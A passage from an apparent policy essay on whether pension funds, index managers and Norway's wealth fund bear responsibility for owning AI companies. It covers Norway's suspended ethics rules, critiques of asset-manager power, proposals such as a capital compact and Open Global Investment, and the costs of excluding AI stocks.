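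Pachoud and Grova's point about mandates is strongest against those who write them, such as pension funds, and weaker against the manager of an existing S&P 500 fund. The largest managers would also face obstacles under US securities and antitrust law if they took all the recommended steps. The argument therefore applies most to large asset owners, such as Norway.

### Norway's rule against complicity

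Norway's wealth fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, invests the state's oil and gas revenue in more than 7,000 companies. It is worth about $2.3 trillion and pays for a quarter of public spending, according to the Xinhua news agency report *世界最大主权基金或解除对涉核武企业投资限制* (惠, 2026). That comes to about $410,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people, who can't sell their share but elect the parliament that oversees the fund. The finance ministry writes the fund's mandate, and Norges Bank invests the money. From 2004 until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics recommended which companies to exclude or keep under observation.

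The ethical rules grew out of a 2003 report by a committee led by law professor Hans Petter Graver. The committee concluded that owning shares in a company that is likely to do something grossly unethical can count as complicity. It reasoned that the fund buys the shares to profit from the company, is connected to the company for as long as it owns them, and is free not to invest. The guidelines that took effect in 2004 therefore excluded companies if there was an unacceptable risk that investing in them would make the fund contribute to serious wrongs, such as grave human rights violations, gross corruption or severe environmental damage.

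None of Graver's reasons depends on the fund's money helping the company, so his view is stricter than theories that require a causal contribution for complicity. The first two reasons also apply to anyone with an index fund, who likewise owns shares for profit and may keep them for decades. The last reason fits the Norwegian state, which can rewrite its own mandate, much better than a pension member whose employer chose the fund.

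The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) later described the aim differently, giving the fund two equally important ethical objectives: to earn returns for present and future generations, and to avoid owning companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms. The test now concerns what the company does, so nobody has to show that the fund's investment contributes to the violations. The last regular changes to the guidelines, in 2021, followed a review summarised in English in the Norwegian government's *Values and Responsibility* (2020). Parliament unanimously affirmed both objectives.

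### From Caterpillar to the suspension

In August 2025, Norges Bank excluded Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery, on the council's advice. The council had found that Israeli authorities were using Caterpillar's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully on a large scale, and that the company had done nothing to prevent it. Norges Bank excluded five Israeli banks at the same time. The fund had owned about 1.2% of Caterpillar, worth $2.1 billion. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", and Senator Lindsey Graham suggested responding with tariffs and visa refusals.

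Caterpillar sells similar machines to builders worldwide, and the council objected to what one customer did with them. The same reasoning could apply to Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, much larger companies that had sold cloud computing services to Israeli authorities. In mid-2025 the fund owned about 1.35% of Microsoft, worth $50 billion, and stakes in Amazon and Alphabet worth roughly half as much each. Together, the three holdings made up about 5% of the fund.

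Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister and a former head of NATO, warned that the council might propose selling the fund's shares in some of the world's largest companies. He thought this would conflict with the fund's purpose as a broad global index fund and reduce its returns, according to *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026). On 4 November 2025, parliament voted 85 to 17 to have the government review the ethical rules and to replace them with temporary ones in the meantime. The anti-nuclear campaign group ICAN Norge complains in *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* that parliament did this without the usual committee scrutiny.

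The government's other reasons were that Norway faced its most serious security situation since the Second World War, that companies' supply chains had become more complicated, and that military technology had become harder to tell from civilian technology. Stoltenberg concluded that it was increasingly difficult to decide what counts as contributing to a serious wrong. This fairly describes cloud computing, since the same data centre can serve a hospital and an army. But this difficulty is a reason to write a clearer test for contribution, not to treat large companies differently from small ones.

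Former council member Cecilie Hellestveit has said that the technology holdings were never at risk. The old procedure gives her claim some support, because the council could only advise, and Norges Bank's board, which had made the final decisions since 2015, could choose to influence a company instead of excluding it. But the council published its advice once the board had decided, which made a refusal awkward, and the board had just accepted the council's advice on Caterpillar. Parliament suspended the process before the council published any recommendation to exclude the three companies, so no one can know what the board would have done.

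### What Norges Bank can still do

Under the temporary rules, Norges Bank can't exclude a company or put it under observation on ethical grounds. The Council on Ethics still looks for companies that break the guidelines and tells the bank about them, but it no longer recommends what action the bank should take. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the council uses the same criteria as before. The bank can then talk to the company, vote against its management, or sell shares for reasons its ordinary investment mandate allows.

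The bank has used some of this freedom. Before Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2025, it announced that, despite the board's opposition, it would support a proposal for a report on the risks of operating in countries with significant human rights concerns. The suspension therefore left the bank with some influence but removed the threat of exclusion, a public judgment that a company has fallen below an ethical minimum.

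The temporary rules also make it harder for Norwegians to follow the council's work. According to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, the council won't publish its new risk assessments but will still publish advice to end an exclusion or observation. The public can therefore learn that the council thinks one company has improved, but not that the council has found serious new wrongdoing at another.

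### What the Gjedrem committee proposed

The government appointed nine people, most of them academics, to review the fund's ethical rules. Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, led the group, which delivered its report on 15 October 2026. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from NHH, the business school where one of the members teaches, summarises the main proposals. The group proposes that when the council finds a risk of serious wrongdoing, Norges Bank should normally try to influence the company first, and exclude it only if this fails. The council would assess the risk, and the bank would choose the measure.

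This order of steps matches the UN Guiding Principles, which also call for trying influence before exit. But the committee's version would make the fund's aim less strict. The ministry's 2025 statement says the fund should "ensure" that it doesn't own companies responsible for serious violations, while the committee's version says it should "seek to avoid" such companies and balance this against its duty to provide for present and future generations.

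The committee would also require Norges Bank to consider more than ethics when it decides whether to exclude a company. Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, describes two new considerations: whether the fund could remain broad, global and diversified without the company, and how strongly the company's home country might react. In the worst case, the fund could lose access to a market through retaliation. The committee uses the American response to the Caterpillar exclusion as an example. Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* on the climate news site Energi og Klima, similarly reports that economic considerations could override ethical ones.

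Under another proposal, selling a generic product would not normally be grounds for exclusion, even if a customer used it to commit serious wrongs. This would have made the Caterpillar exclusion unlikely, because bulldozers are generic. Most cloud services are generic too.

Under the proposals, Norges Bank would still publish which companies it excludes and why, but the council's advice would stay confidential. Norwegians would therefore not learn about cases where the council found an unacceptable risk but the bank kept the shares, whether to stay diversified or because it feared retaliation.

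### Too big to exclude

Schjerva, who works for the public affairs firm Rud Pedersen, argues that the first new consideration would make the largest companies "too big to exclude". A few American technology companies make up so much of the indexes that the bank could refuse to exclude one even if its conduct met every ethical test for exclusion, a protection that a small company would not have. The committee does not specify how large a company must be before diversification counts, so the bank would have wide discretion.

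This is Pachoud and Grova's objection applied to a specific rule, and it is largely right. A company's weight in the index has nothing to do with how badly it behaves. Considering diversification is easier to defend for a group of companies than for one. If the fund excluded every large cloud provider, it would no longer be a broad index fund, but excluding one would have a much smaller effect. The committee could have met much of Schjerva's objection by considering diversification only when judging the combined size of all exclusions, although the largest companies would still take up most of whatever total was allowed.

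Schjerva also objects that taking retaliation into account rewards those who threaten it. An American president wouldn't have to impose tariffs or visa restrictions if Norges Bank believed the threat and kept the shares. Companies from powerful countries would get protection that companies from small countries lack, and American companies would have another reason to give money to a president who might defend them. The Financial Times commentator Martin Sandbu, whom Tollersrud quotes, likewise thinks weakening the council invites political interests at home and abroad to put more pressure on Norway.

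The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), a report to parliament, warns that others may see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy and react against it. More than half of the fund is in the United States, so a special American tax that took 1% of those assets, for example, would cost Norway over $11 billion. Ida Wolden Bache, the governor of Norges Bank, said in a speech reported in Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* that some practices might strengthen Norwegians' confidence in the fund while weakening its position and investment opportunities abroad.

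But the international standards give little support for staying invested out of fear of retaliation. Under the Guiding Principles, an investor can consider whether leaving would damage people's rights, and a loss large enough to threaten pensions or hospitals might count as such damage. Otherwise, an investor that stays with an abusive company is expected to accept the consequences, and the principles don't list a foreign government's anger as a reason to stay. Norway's trade union confederation, LO (2026), says Stoltenberg has assured it that the new rules will be based on the Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines. He could try to keep that promise by treating the largest companies as crucial, but the bank would then have to show that it was still trying to change them.

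### No decision yet

The government has not yet adopted the proposals. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said in October that a public consultation would come first, and parliament will reportedly vote in spring 2027. The temporary rules continue to apply until new ones take effect.

Støre's Labour Party governs without a majority and needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to support its budget. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) describes angry reactions from both parties, above all to a proposal to let the fund own some makers of nuclear weapons. The right-wing Progress Party welcomed the report, and the Conservatives called it a good starting point. Labour and Progress hold 100 of the 169 seats, so they could pass the new rules together if Labour were willing to anger its usual partners.

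### Which parts of the reasoning apply to AI risk?

The Norwegian dispute arose over war, human rights and nuclear weapons, not catastrophic AI risk, but some of the reasoning also applies to that risk. Schjerva mentions AI only as one of several ethical questions about technology companies, alongside surveillance, military technology and privacy.

Norway's test of "unacceptable risk" covers future harm, so the fund can exclude a company before a disaster happens. That suits AI better than voting policies that apply only after a company has hurt its shareholders. But the council has usually judged future risk from documented past conduct, such as the demolition of homes. It would have much less evidence of this kind when judging whether an AI company might lose control of a future model. It could look at whether the company tests its models, publishes the results and keeps its own safety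 promises.

The rule on nuclear weapons avoids this difficulty because it excludes companies for what they make, however carefully they behave. It is also the closest thing in Norway's rules to a policy on human extinction. Fawzi Warsame, who leads Labour's youth wing, defended the rule by saying that Norway can't rely on earning money "at the risk of wiping out humanity". A similar rule for AI might exclude any company that trains models above a certain level of ability without safeguards that outsiders have checked. It would need a definition of dangerous AI as clear as the definition of a nuclear weapon, and no such definition exists.

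The Gjedrem committee's proposed exception suggests how such a rule might weaken over time. Under it, the fund could own nuclear weapons makers based in allied states that are allowed to have such weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stoltenberg calls the present ban a paradox, because Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent but can't invest in the companies behind it. Norwegian ministries and businesses also rely on American AI, so a future minister could call a ban on AI companies a paradox too. The argument is weak in both cases, because a country can depend on a product without owning shares in its maker.

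Treating generic products leniently would help AI developers more in some cases than in others. If a terrorist used a general-purpose AI model to help design a virus, the developer could say that it had sold the same model to millions of harmless customers, much as Caterpillar could about its bulldozers. This defence is less convincing when the developer knows about the danger and could block such requests. It does not apply if the developer loses control of its own system, because no customer has misused anything.

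The two new considerations would protect large AI companies more than almost any others. Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet are among the fund's biggest holdings, and the US government treats AI as a strategic technology, so the need for diversification and the risk of retaliation would both count against excluding them. A newly listed developer such as Anthropic would get less protection from the diversification consideration, because its freely traded shares are probably a much smaller part of the global market. Norges Bank could exclude Anthropic and keep Alphabet even if the two were equally reckless.

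Trying to influence AI companies before selling their shares makes sense, because selling shares in a profitable company barely affects what it can build. But this can take years, and the committee's general rule leaves Norges Bank to decide when the attempt has failed. The bank could limit the delay by setting a date after which it would vote against the company's chair. This would be consistent with the fund's diversification and index mandate, since the fund would keep all its shares.

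## Should fund managers be the ones to restrain AI companies?

Someone who can easily prevent a disaster usually ought to do it, but only if the means are permissible. A general could perhaps get an AI safety law passed by surrounding the legislature with tanks, but nobody thinks the general has a duty to do so. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have some power over AI companies, but they have a duty to use it only if using it is permissible.

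In *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism*, Forrester argues that large asset managers also lack the right to make policy through companies, even when the policy is good. (ESG stands for the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors apply to companies.) The main argument runs as follows:

1. Political power is the ability to influence the rules that everyone must live by.
2. Large managers can influence the rules for almost all listed companies, which make up a large part of commercial life.
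3. Such power is legitimate only if those who hold it answer to everyone, with each person counting equally.
4. The managers' staff answer to no voters, and clients who hold them to account count in proportion to their money.
5. The managers' power over companies' social and environmental conduct is therefore illegitimate.

Forrester calls this power "quasi-political", because a manager can't jail anyone or directly control private companies. To show how it resembles government, he notes that Norway has required by law that 40% of public companies' directors be women, while BlackRock has pressed American companies to appoint at least two women. Engine No. 1 won its seats on ExxonMobil's board on the same day in 2021 that a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut emissions. An appeals court overturned the Shell order in 2024, but no court reviews whether a BlackRock vote was good policy.

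The claim about the managers' influence is the easiest to doubt. ExxonMobil went on to buy a large oil producer, and AI companies have ignored most shareholder proposals. Forrester replies that managers have more power than they use. If so, the objection matters most when managers start using that power effectively, which is what people worried about AI hope will happen.

A few hundred people now decide how the three firms vote. Forrester compares them to the Federal Reserve's governors, who are also unelected experts but are appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Letting clients direct the votes might make the voting more accountable, but it would give someone with $10 million a hundred times the say of someone with $100,000. People without shares would have no say, even though an AI catastrophe could kill all of them.

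Forrester also argues that managers can't consistently serve the public even if they want to. They must seek returns for clients who own the whole market, and those returns rise when the economy grows but also when companies pay workers less or charge customers more. He calls index funds a "capital union" because they let the owners of rival companies pursue their common interests against everyone else. In a footnote, he wonders whether it would be fair to cap the funds' share of capital at the share of workers in trade unions, about a tenth in the United States.

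This second argument is weaker for catastrophic risk. Shareholders' returns don't reflect most of the harm a catastrophe would do, so a manager who counts only returns will usually want too little caution. If even such a manager supports a safety measure, the measure probably isn't too strict. The exceptions are measures that also protect profits, such as an expensive safety licence that keeps new competitors out.

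### Spending clients' money on causes they didn't choose

Critics on the American right object for different reasons. In a 2022 letter to Chevron, Vivek Ramaswamy, who promoted funds opposed to ESG investing, wrote that elected officials should decide how to address climate change and that the big managers were not Chevron's real owners. Nineteen state attorneys general accused BlackRock of sacrificing returns on their citizens' money. *ESG is Not Libertarian* argues that making people invest according to someone else's ideals for society infringes on their personal freedom.

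These critics have influence in Washington. *'ESG Hasn't Gone Away'* (Lucas, June 2026) reports a conservative group's argument that the Trump administration could curb the largest managers' ESG influence. *SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) describes the SEC's October report as part of a wider campaign against investor activism on climate risks.

Forrester thinks the critics are wrong to accuse fund managers of disloyalty. Index clients own the whole market, so protecting it from a shared danger serves them. He sees a different problem, which is that serving clients this way now involves governing people who aren't clients.

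That reply works only if the danger is real, and clients disagree about whether it is. If a measure cut the value of Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta by a fifth, a saver who expects no catastrophe would see a $4,000 loss with no benefit. The same saver would have little reason to object if the manager asked Microsoft to publish the results of outside safety tests, because that would cost shareholders almost nothing. And if the manager votes with the board instead, savers who fear AI didn't choose that either.

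### Is doing nothing more legitimate?

Forrester points out that a manager who stays quiet still has influence, because executives notice the lack of pressure. Abstaining also makes everyone else's votes count for more. If index managers cast a fifth of the votes that Alphabet's founders don't control, and then stopped voting, the founders' share of the vote would rise from 52.9% to about 58%.

Forrester also accepts that when regulation is necessary, rules from managers are better than no rules. Governments may be too slow to regulate AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) argues that if AI improved very quickly, ordinary rule-making couldn't keep up, much as nobody can run a military campaign by issuing regulations. But his argument supports giving more discretion to executives and to officials who work closely with them. Shareholders usually vote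 once a year, so they are poorly placed to handle an emergency.

It also matters why a government hasn't acted. Managers who ask companies to take precautions against a danger the legislature has never considered are filling a gap, but managers who impose safety rules the legislature has debated and rejected are overruling it.

Managers could avoid much of this problem by supporting regulation and leaving the decision to elected governments. Forrester proposes that managers make companies disclose their spending on lobbying, political campaigns and public relations, and eventually make them stop trying to buy political influence. For example, a manager could oppose Meta's directors if the company secretly lobbied against an AI safety law. That would be less intrusive than telling Meta which models it may train. Lobbying for the law would be harder to defend than making Meta stop its political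 spending, because the manager would be adding its own money to politics.

### Who should cast the votes instead?

Forrester considers several reforms. The table adds the main difficulty that each would face, particularly at AI companies.

| Reform | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Nationalise index funds | The government would gain immense control over most large companies |
| Let clients direct the votes | The rich would have most of the say, and few savers would vote |
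| Give votes only to public pension funds and democracies' wealth funds | People elsewhere would bear the risk without a vote |
| Make managers disclose all their contacts with companies | The managers would keep their power |
| Bar index funds from voting | Founders and other large shareholders would gain power |
| Give the votes to employees | AI companies pay many employees in stock, so they may favour fast growth |
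| Give the votes to a panel chosen by lot | Lobbyists could concentrate on a handful of people |

He tentatively favours taking the votes away from the managers and sharing them more widely. In one version, a lottery would choose a panel of about five people from everyone who owns any of a company's shares, even through a fund, with each owner having the same chance of selection. The panel would attend the annual meeting for a modest stipend and cast roughly 25% of the votes.

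Such a panel would need support from only a third of the remaining shares to win a majority, so its members would have good reason to study the question, while a saver who directs 11 votes at Microsoft has almost none. People without shares could join the lottery by putting a very small amount in an index fund. The panel still couldn't outvote the founders of Alphabet or Meta, and it would represent only the company's shareholders, although its decisions about AI could affect people in every country.

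### The capital compact

*How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?* (Friedman, 2026) proposes a "capital compact" among sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and large endowments. Project Syndicate published the article on 26 May 2026, after Pope Leo XIV had warned about AI in his first encyclical. Friedman doubts that the Church or competing governments can restrain AI, but thinks that large asset owners can, because they would lose money from a disaster anywhere. Alex Friedman is a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation and co-founded Novata, which helps investors collect data on the companies they own.

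Members would treat existential risk as a binding consideration in their investments. They would agree on a few measures, such as independent safety audits and human oversight of critical decisions, and require every manager they hire to report on them. A new nonprofit would combine the reports anonymously and publish benchmarks, and each member would disclose how its own portfolio compared. Companies in high-risk fields would have to undergo audits and show that they follow risk-management rules before receiving members' capital.

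Friedman cites three precedents. Under the Sullivan Principles of 1977, investors used their money to press American companies in apartheid South Africa to treat workers better, though Leon Sullivan, the minister who wrote the principles, gave up on them ten years later and called for a boycott. The Carbon Disclosure Project began with investors who wanted comparable climate data, and thousands of companies now report through it. In 1971, American insurers created the Insurance Services Office to pool their loss records, because no single insurer had enough data to price complex risks.

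Friedman uses the insurers' example to argue that the compact carries "no antitrust risk", but insurers have themselves faced an antitrust suit. In the late 1980s, a group of US states alleged that the Insurance Services Office and several insurers had conspired to restrict what liability policies covered. The case reached the Supreme Court in 1993, and the defendants later settled. Pooling anonymous data may well be safe, but jointly refusing capital to companies that fail an audit looks more like a boycott. Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk* reports that the SEC has since warned investors that acting together to influence companies could bring extra scrutiny.

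The compact would also have less financial power than Friedman suggests. He says its potential members manage over $75 trillion, or about 70% of world GDP, and describes them as owning most of the world economy. But GDP measures one year's output, and the world's assets are worth several times that. Refusing to buy existing Microsoft shares would barely affect what the company can build, so the audit condition would matter mainly to companies that need to sell new shares or bonds.

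Forrester might prefer the compact to relying on BlackRock to restrain AI companies, because he wants managers of public money to set the agenda for shareholders. However, he would give votes only to institutions that answer to a democratic public, and some of the largest sovereign funds belong to autocracies. Friedman calls the compact risk management, not a "values initiative", but someone still has to decide which dangers count and how much safety is enough.

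### Making the whole world a shareholder

Bostrom sees wide shareholding as part of the solution. Under his "Open Global Investment" model, one or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. People and governments around the world could buy shares in the companies, and the home government would set safety rules but promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" in a preamble to a later version of his paper. The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic have since moved the world closer to it.

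Bostrom gives three main reasons for his model. Property law may be sturdier than a new institution for AI. Spreading ownership and control widely would give powerful people a reason to defend the company's property rights, and rival countries slightly less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. Governments and companies might also realistically adopt the model, even if AGI is only a few years away. Bostrom sees a further advantage over a national project, in which only the government could block something dangerous, because under his model the company could block it too.

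Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership today is lower, at 0.90 to 0.92.

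But a company can have many owners and still be controlled by a few. To illustrate how a company could separate profits from votes, Bostrom describes one class of shares with one vote each and another with 1,000. If the 1,000-vote shares made up 1% of all shares, their holders would have 91% of the votes. He would like votes to be widely spread too, and compares managers who vote for millions of clients to elected representatives. Forrester would answer that elections give one vote per person, not per dollar.

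*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) summarises the model and the criticisms of it. One critic, who turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion to avoid contributing to the danger from AI, objects that the model rewards founders and early investors who increased that danger. Bostrom replies that the economy doesn't generally reward people according to their effect on existential risk, and that governments could still tax enormous gains more heavily.

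Another reader suggested making AI companies liable under a formula from the economist Robin Hanson:

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

Here *D* is the damages owed, *H* is the harm, *M* is a fixed extra amount, *F* is a multiplier above 1, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, such as an AI deceiving people or improving itself. If *M* and *H* were $1 billion each, *F* were 2 and three signs were present, the company would owe $16 billion. Even shareholders who care only about that company would then want it to avoid near misses, but no court could collect damages after human extinction.

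More investment might also speed up the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, and can raise or lower the risk depending on the size of the market. Other critics think Bostrom's proposal would entrench shareholders, who could block later reforms, and that it would not help if safety required stopping AGI altogether. Bostrom accepts that it isn't a plan for stopping, but thinks researchers are more likely to make AI safe than governments are to shut it down. The two criticisms are connected, because the shareholders he expects to defend their company against seizure would have the same financial reason to fight a ban.

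Giving everyone shares would weaken Forrester's objection, because he thinks power through ownership is less troubling when wealth is more equal. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes OpenAI's idea of a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an AI sovereign wealth fund that would also create government oversight, according to Fortune (2026). A fund that only paid dividends would not give citizens any control over the risk.

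### What managers may still do

Suppose someone who owns a tenth of a building learns that a tenant is storing explosives there. She has to do something about it, such as confronting the tenant or calling the police, even though owning part of the building doesn't give her the authority to search the neighbours' homes or write the town's fire code.

A fund manager is in a similar position. It can ask Microsoft who tests its models, vote against directors who break the company's own safety promises, and tell legislators what it has learned, all without making rules for an industry. Forrester's objection does not excuse it from doing these things while it holds the shares. The objection is much stronger against a few managers agreeing among themselves how fast every laboratory may develop AI. But slowing all the laboratories together would probably reduce the risk far more than restraining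 one company, so investors who want a general slowdown should ask governments to impose it.

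## Does having little choice excuse anyone, and how should responsibility be divided?

Savers, trustees and fund managers can all say they had little choice about owning AI companies. That can mean at least three things. Suppose a tenant's building has a coal boiler that pollutes the neighbourhood.

- *No alternative exists.* It is freezing and the flat has no other heating. Nobody can blame the tenant for staying warm.
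- *Every alternative is costly.* She could run electric heaters for an extra $2,000 each winter. Whether this excuses her depends on what she can afford and how much harm she would prevent.
- *Someone else made the choice.* The landlord installed the boiler before she moved in. She isn't to blame for choosing coal, but if the landlord later asks the tenants whether to replace it, she has to answer for what she says.

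Even a complete excuse removes only blame. The tenant may still have a duty to act now, for example by signing a petition for a new boiler.

### Workers who never picked a fund

About 61% of the American workplace plans that Vanguard administers enrol new employees automatically, according to Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026). In those plans 94% of eligible employees take part, compared with 64% where employees have to sign up. If the employers are otherwise similar, nearly a third of the savers in automatic plans are there only because of the default. Vanguard's clients may not be typical. In a broader survey reported by the trade publication PLANSPONSOR, 50.2% of employers used automatic enrolment.

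The default is usually a target-date fund, which holds mostly shares for young workers and moves towards bonds as they approach retirement. Two-thirds of the savers in Vanguard's plans hold a single fund, nearly always a target-date fund. A saver with the median balance of $44,115 and the median 89% in shares would have about $5,600 in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta if the saver's shares followed the MSCI World index.

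These workers do have alternatives. The average plan offers 17.7 options, counting each series of target-date funds as one, and 98% of plans include a bond fund. But only 17% offer a socially responsible share fund, and such funds often screen for tobacco and weapons, not AI risk. A brokerage window, which lets savers buy thousands of individual shares and funds, is available in 23% of plans, and 1% of savers with access use it.

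So a worker can rarely claim that she has no alternative, but the only one that almost every plan offers is to give up shares. If shares earn 6% a year and bonds 2%, moving $44,115 into bonds would leave her about $76,000 poorer after 20 years, with practically no effect on any AI company. That is a good excuse for keeping the fund. Her employer's decision to put her in the fund is a good excuse for owning it, at least until she learns what it holds. Neither excuses her from steps that take almost no effort, such as asking the committee in charge of the plan how the fund's manager votes on AI.

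About 95% of the savers who manage their own accounts made no trades in 2025. They may be content, unaware or too busy, so their inaction isn't evidence that they agreed to own AI companies.

### What does it cost to leave AI companies out?

Someone with a brokerage account can avoid AI companies, so their excuse has to be the cost. Suppose AI companies make up a fraction *w* of the market and return *A* in a given year, while all other companies return *B*. The index returns *wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*. A fund without AI companies returns *B*, so the difference between the fund and the index is

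*B* − [*wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*] = *w*(*B* − *A*).

If *w* is 35%, the investor falls 3.5 percentage points behind the index when AI companies beat the rest by 10 points, and finishes 3.5 points ahead when they trail by 10.

The tracking error is therefore *w* times the standard deviation of the gap between the two groups. Assuming a standard deviation of 15%, the tracking error is 0.35 × 15%, or about 5.3% a year. If the gap averages zero, the fund would finish within 5.3 points of the index in roughly two years out of three. The value of *w* depends on which companies count as AI companies. With the same 15%, leaving out only the four companies would give a tracking error of 3.0%, and leaving out all 41 on Bianco's list would give 7.3%. The gap probably varies more for a narrower group.

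A tracking error of 5.3% is a risk of earning more or less than the index, not a yearly loss. A fund without AI companies might even be steadier than the index. Suppose AI companies' returns have a standard deviation of 25%, other companies' returns have one of 16%, and the correlation between them is 0.82. These figures produce the 15% standard deviation for the difference between the two groups' returns. The whole index then has a standard deviation of 18.3%, while the fund without AI companies has one of 16%.

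AI shares have recently had both large gains and large losses. Worldwide, they earned an extra 11 percentage points a year over roughly two years, according to Wallstreetcn's *如何回避AI？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Excluding a group making up 35% of the market with that lead would have reduced returns by 3.9 points a year if the lead was measured against other companies, or 5.9 if it was measured against the whole market. Nvidia's shares then fell by 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November 2026, according to John's *'There is no escaping'* (2026). A fund with 8% of its money in Nvidia at the peak would have lost 3.8% of its value from that fall. Nvidia rose 31% the next trading day, when its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive.

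Over a long period, good and bad years partly cancel out. If each year's gap is independent of the last, the average yearly gap over 30 years has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. A difference of one point a year still adds up to a lot of money for a retirement saver. After 30 years, $100,000 becomes $432,000 at 5% a year, $574,000 at 6% and $761,000 at 7%. Someone who leaves out AI companies can't know in advance which of these they will get.

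Higher fees are a certain cost. Booth, in *Index Funds and the Duty to Diversify*, compares an average active fund, which charges about 0.65% a year, with an index fund that charges 0.05%. If shares return 6% a year, an investor with $100,000 would have about $9,800 less in the active fund after ten years. But an index fund that excludes some companies could charge much closer to 0.05%, because running it doesn't require researching companies.

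### Is it irrational not to index?

Booth, a law professor at Villanova University, thinks an ordinary investor in shares would be irrational not to use an index fund. Owning many companies removes most of the risk from any one of them failing, without lowering the average return. About 20 companies are enough for this, but shares in 20 technology companies could still all fall together. An index fund spreads the money across industries in proportion to each company's market value.

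Lower risk also helps savings grow. If a fund gains 30% one year and loses 30% the next, $100 becomes $91. If another fund gains 10% and then loses 10%, $100 becomes $99, although both funds had an average return of zero. Booth concludes that advisers have a legal duty to recommend indexing to ordinary clients, who have "no real choice".

Booth means by this that the alternatives are worse, not that there are none. The argument is convincing against a fund that picks a few dozen shares, but much less convincing against an index fund that leaves out only four companies. It also weakens as the largest companies make up more of the index. Booth notes that no company exceeded 5% of the S&P 500 in 35 of the 45 years since 1980, and treats the three that did at the end of 2024 as a probable anomaly. Nvidia and Microsoft were still above 5% in October 2026.

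Booth considers reducing this concentration by either capping each company at 3% of the index or holding equal amounts of each. The capped index has done worse than the ordinary one, though any cap will look bad after a period in which the biggest companies did unusually well. Holding equal amounts raises trading costs, because that version of the index had to replace 21% of its holdings in 2024, compared with 3% for the ordinary index.

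Even if indexing is the most sensible way to save, it doesn't settle what savers owe other people. A nurse whose only sensible way to get to work is by car still has to keep the brakes working.

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed network of investors, puts more weight on the choices that passive investors make. PRI's *How can a passive investor be a responsible investor?*, based on a 2019 consultation, points out that someone still has to actively decide which index to follow. It advises asset owners to reconsider that decision and to get better reporting from their managers. This is compatible with most of Booth's argument, because an ordinary saver can be right to buy an index fund even if the trustees of a large pension fund are responsible for which index their fund follows.

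### Trustees, managers and index providers

Trustees choose investments for their members, so they can't say that someone else made the choice. They can say that leaving AI companies out would be costly and that their fiduciary duty limits the risks they may take with members' money. State and local pension funds in the United States hold at least $578 billion of AI-related investments, or 9% of their assets, according to the Equable Institute, a nonprofit that studies pensions. Its director, Anthony Randazzo, said that "there is no escaping" the market's ups and downs at this level of concentration. If the funds lose money, taxpayers may have to pay more or accept worse public services.

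Randazzo also says many trustees don't know how much of their fund depends on AI. They could find out by reviewing their holdings. Wallstreetcn reports that the Los Angeles County pension fund did this in 2026 and estimated that 8 to 19% of its holdings were related to AI. The range is wide because there is no agreed definition of an AI investment, but even a rough estimate makes ignorance a weaker excuse.

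Some large funds have already moved away from the index. CalPERS held 46 million Nvidia shares in June 2026, down from about 76 million six months earlier. *Pensionsjättar minskar exponeringen mot USA* (Stenlund, 2026) describes a Financial Times report in October on pension managers that had reduced US shares below their weight in global indexes. They include the Australian Retirement Trust, Canada's La Caisse and Britain's People's Pension, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ. Several said they worried about having too much money in the same few companies, not that they doubted AI's prospects. About three-quarters of the 167 pension institutions surveyed by Create-Research and Amundi had moved up to 10% of their assets out of the United States.

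These funds were trying to protect returns, not to make AI safer. But their decisions show that trustees are free to depart from the index when they see a good enough reason. There is weaker evidence that they can avoid AI companies altogether. "Up to 10%" could be a very small amount, and money that leaves the United States may go to AI companies elsewhere. Three chipmakers make up more than a quarter of the main index of emerging-market shares. Kari Vatanen of the Finnish pension insurer Elo also warns that limiting AI investments could hurt returns if AI dominates the market for several more years.

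An asset manager has a better excuse for what an existing index fund owns, because clients paid it to copy the index. But the manager chose to sell this product and could also offer a fund that excludes AI developers. A restaurant that promises delivery within ten minutes can't use that promise to excuse its drivers' speeding. The promise to copy the index also leaves the manager free to decide how to vote the fund's shares.

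Booth thinks index managers shouldn't spend clients' money on influencing individual companies, since improving one company does little for a diversified fund. He allows a possible exception for a change in corporate governance that would make many companies better off. A measure that reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe would also make many companies better off, so the exception could cover it.

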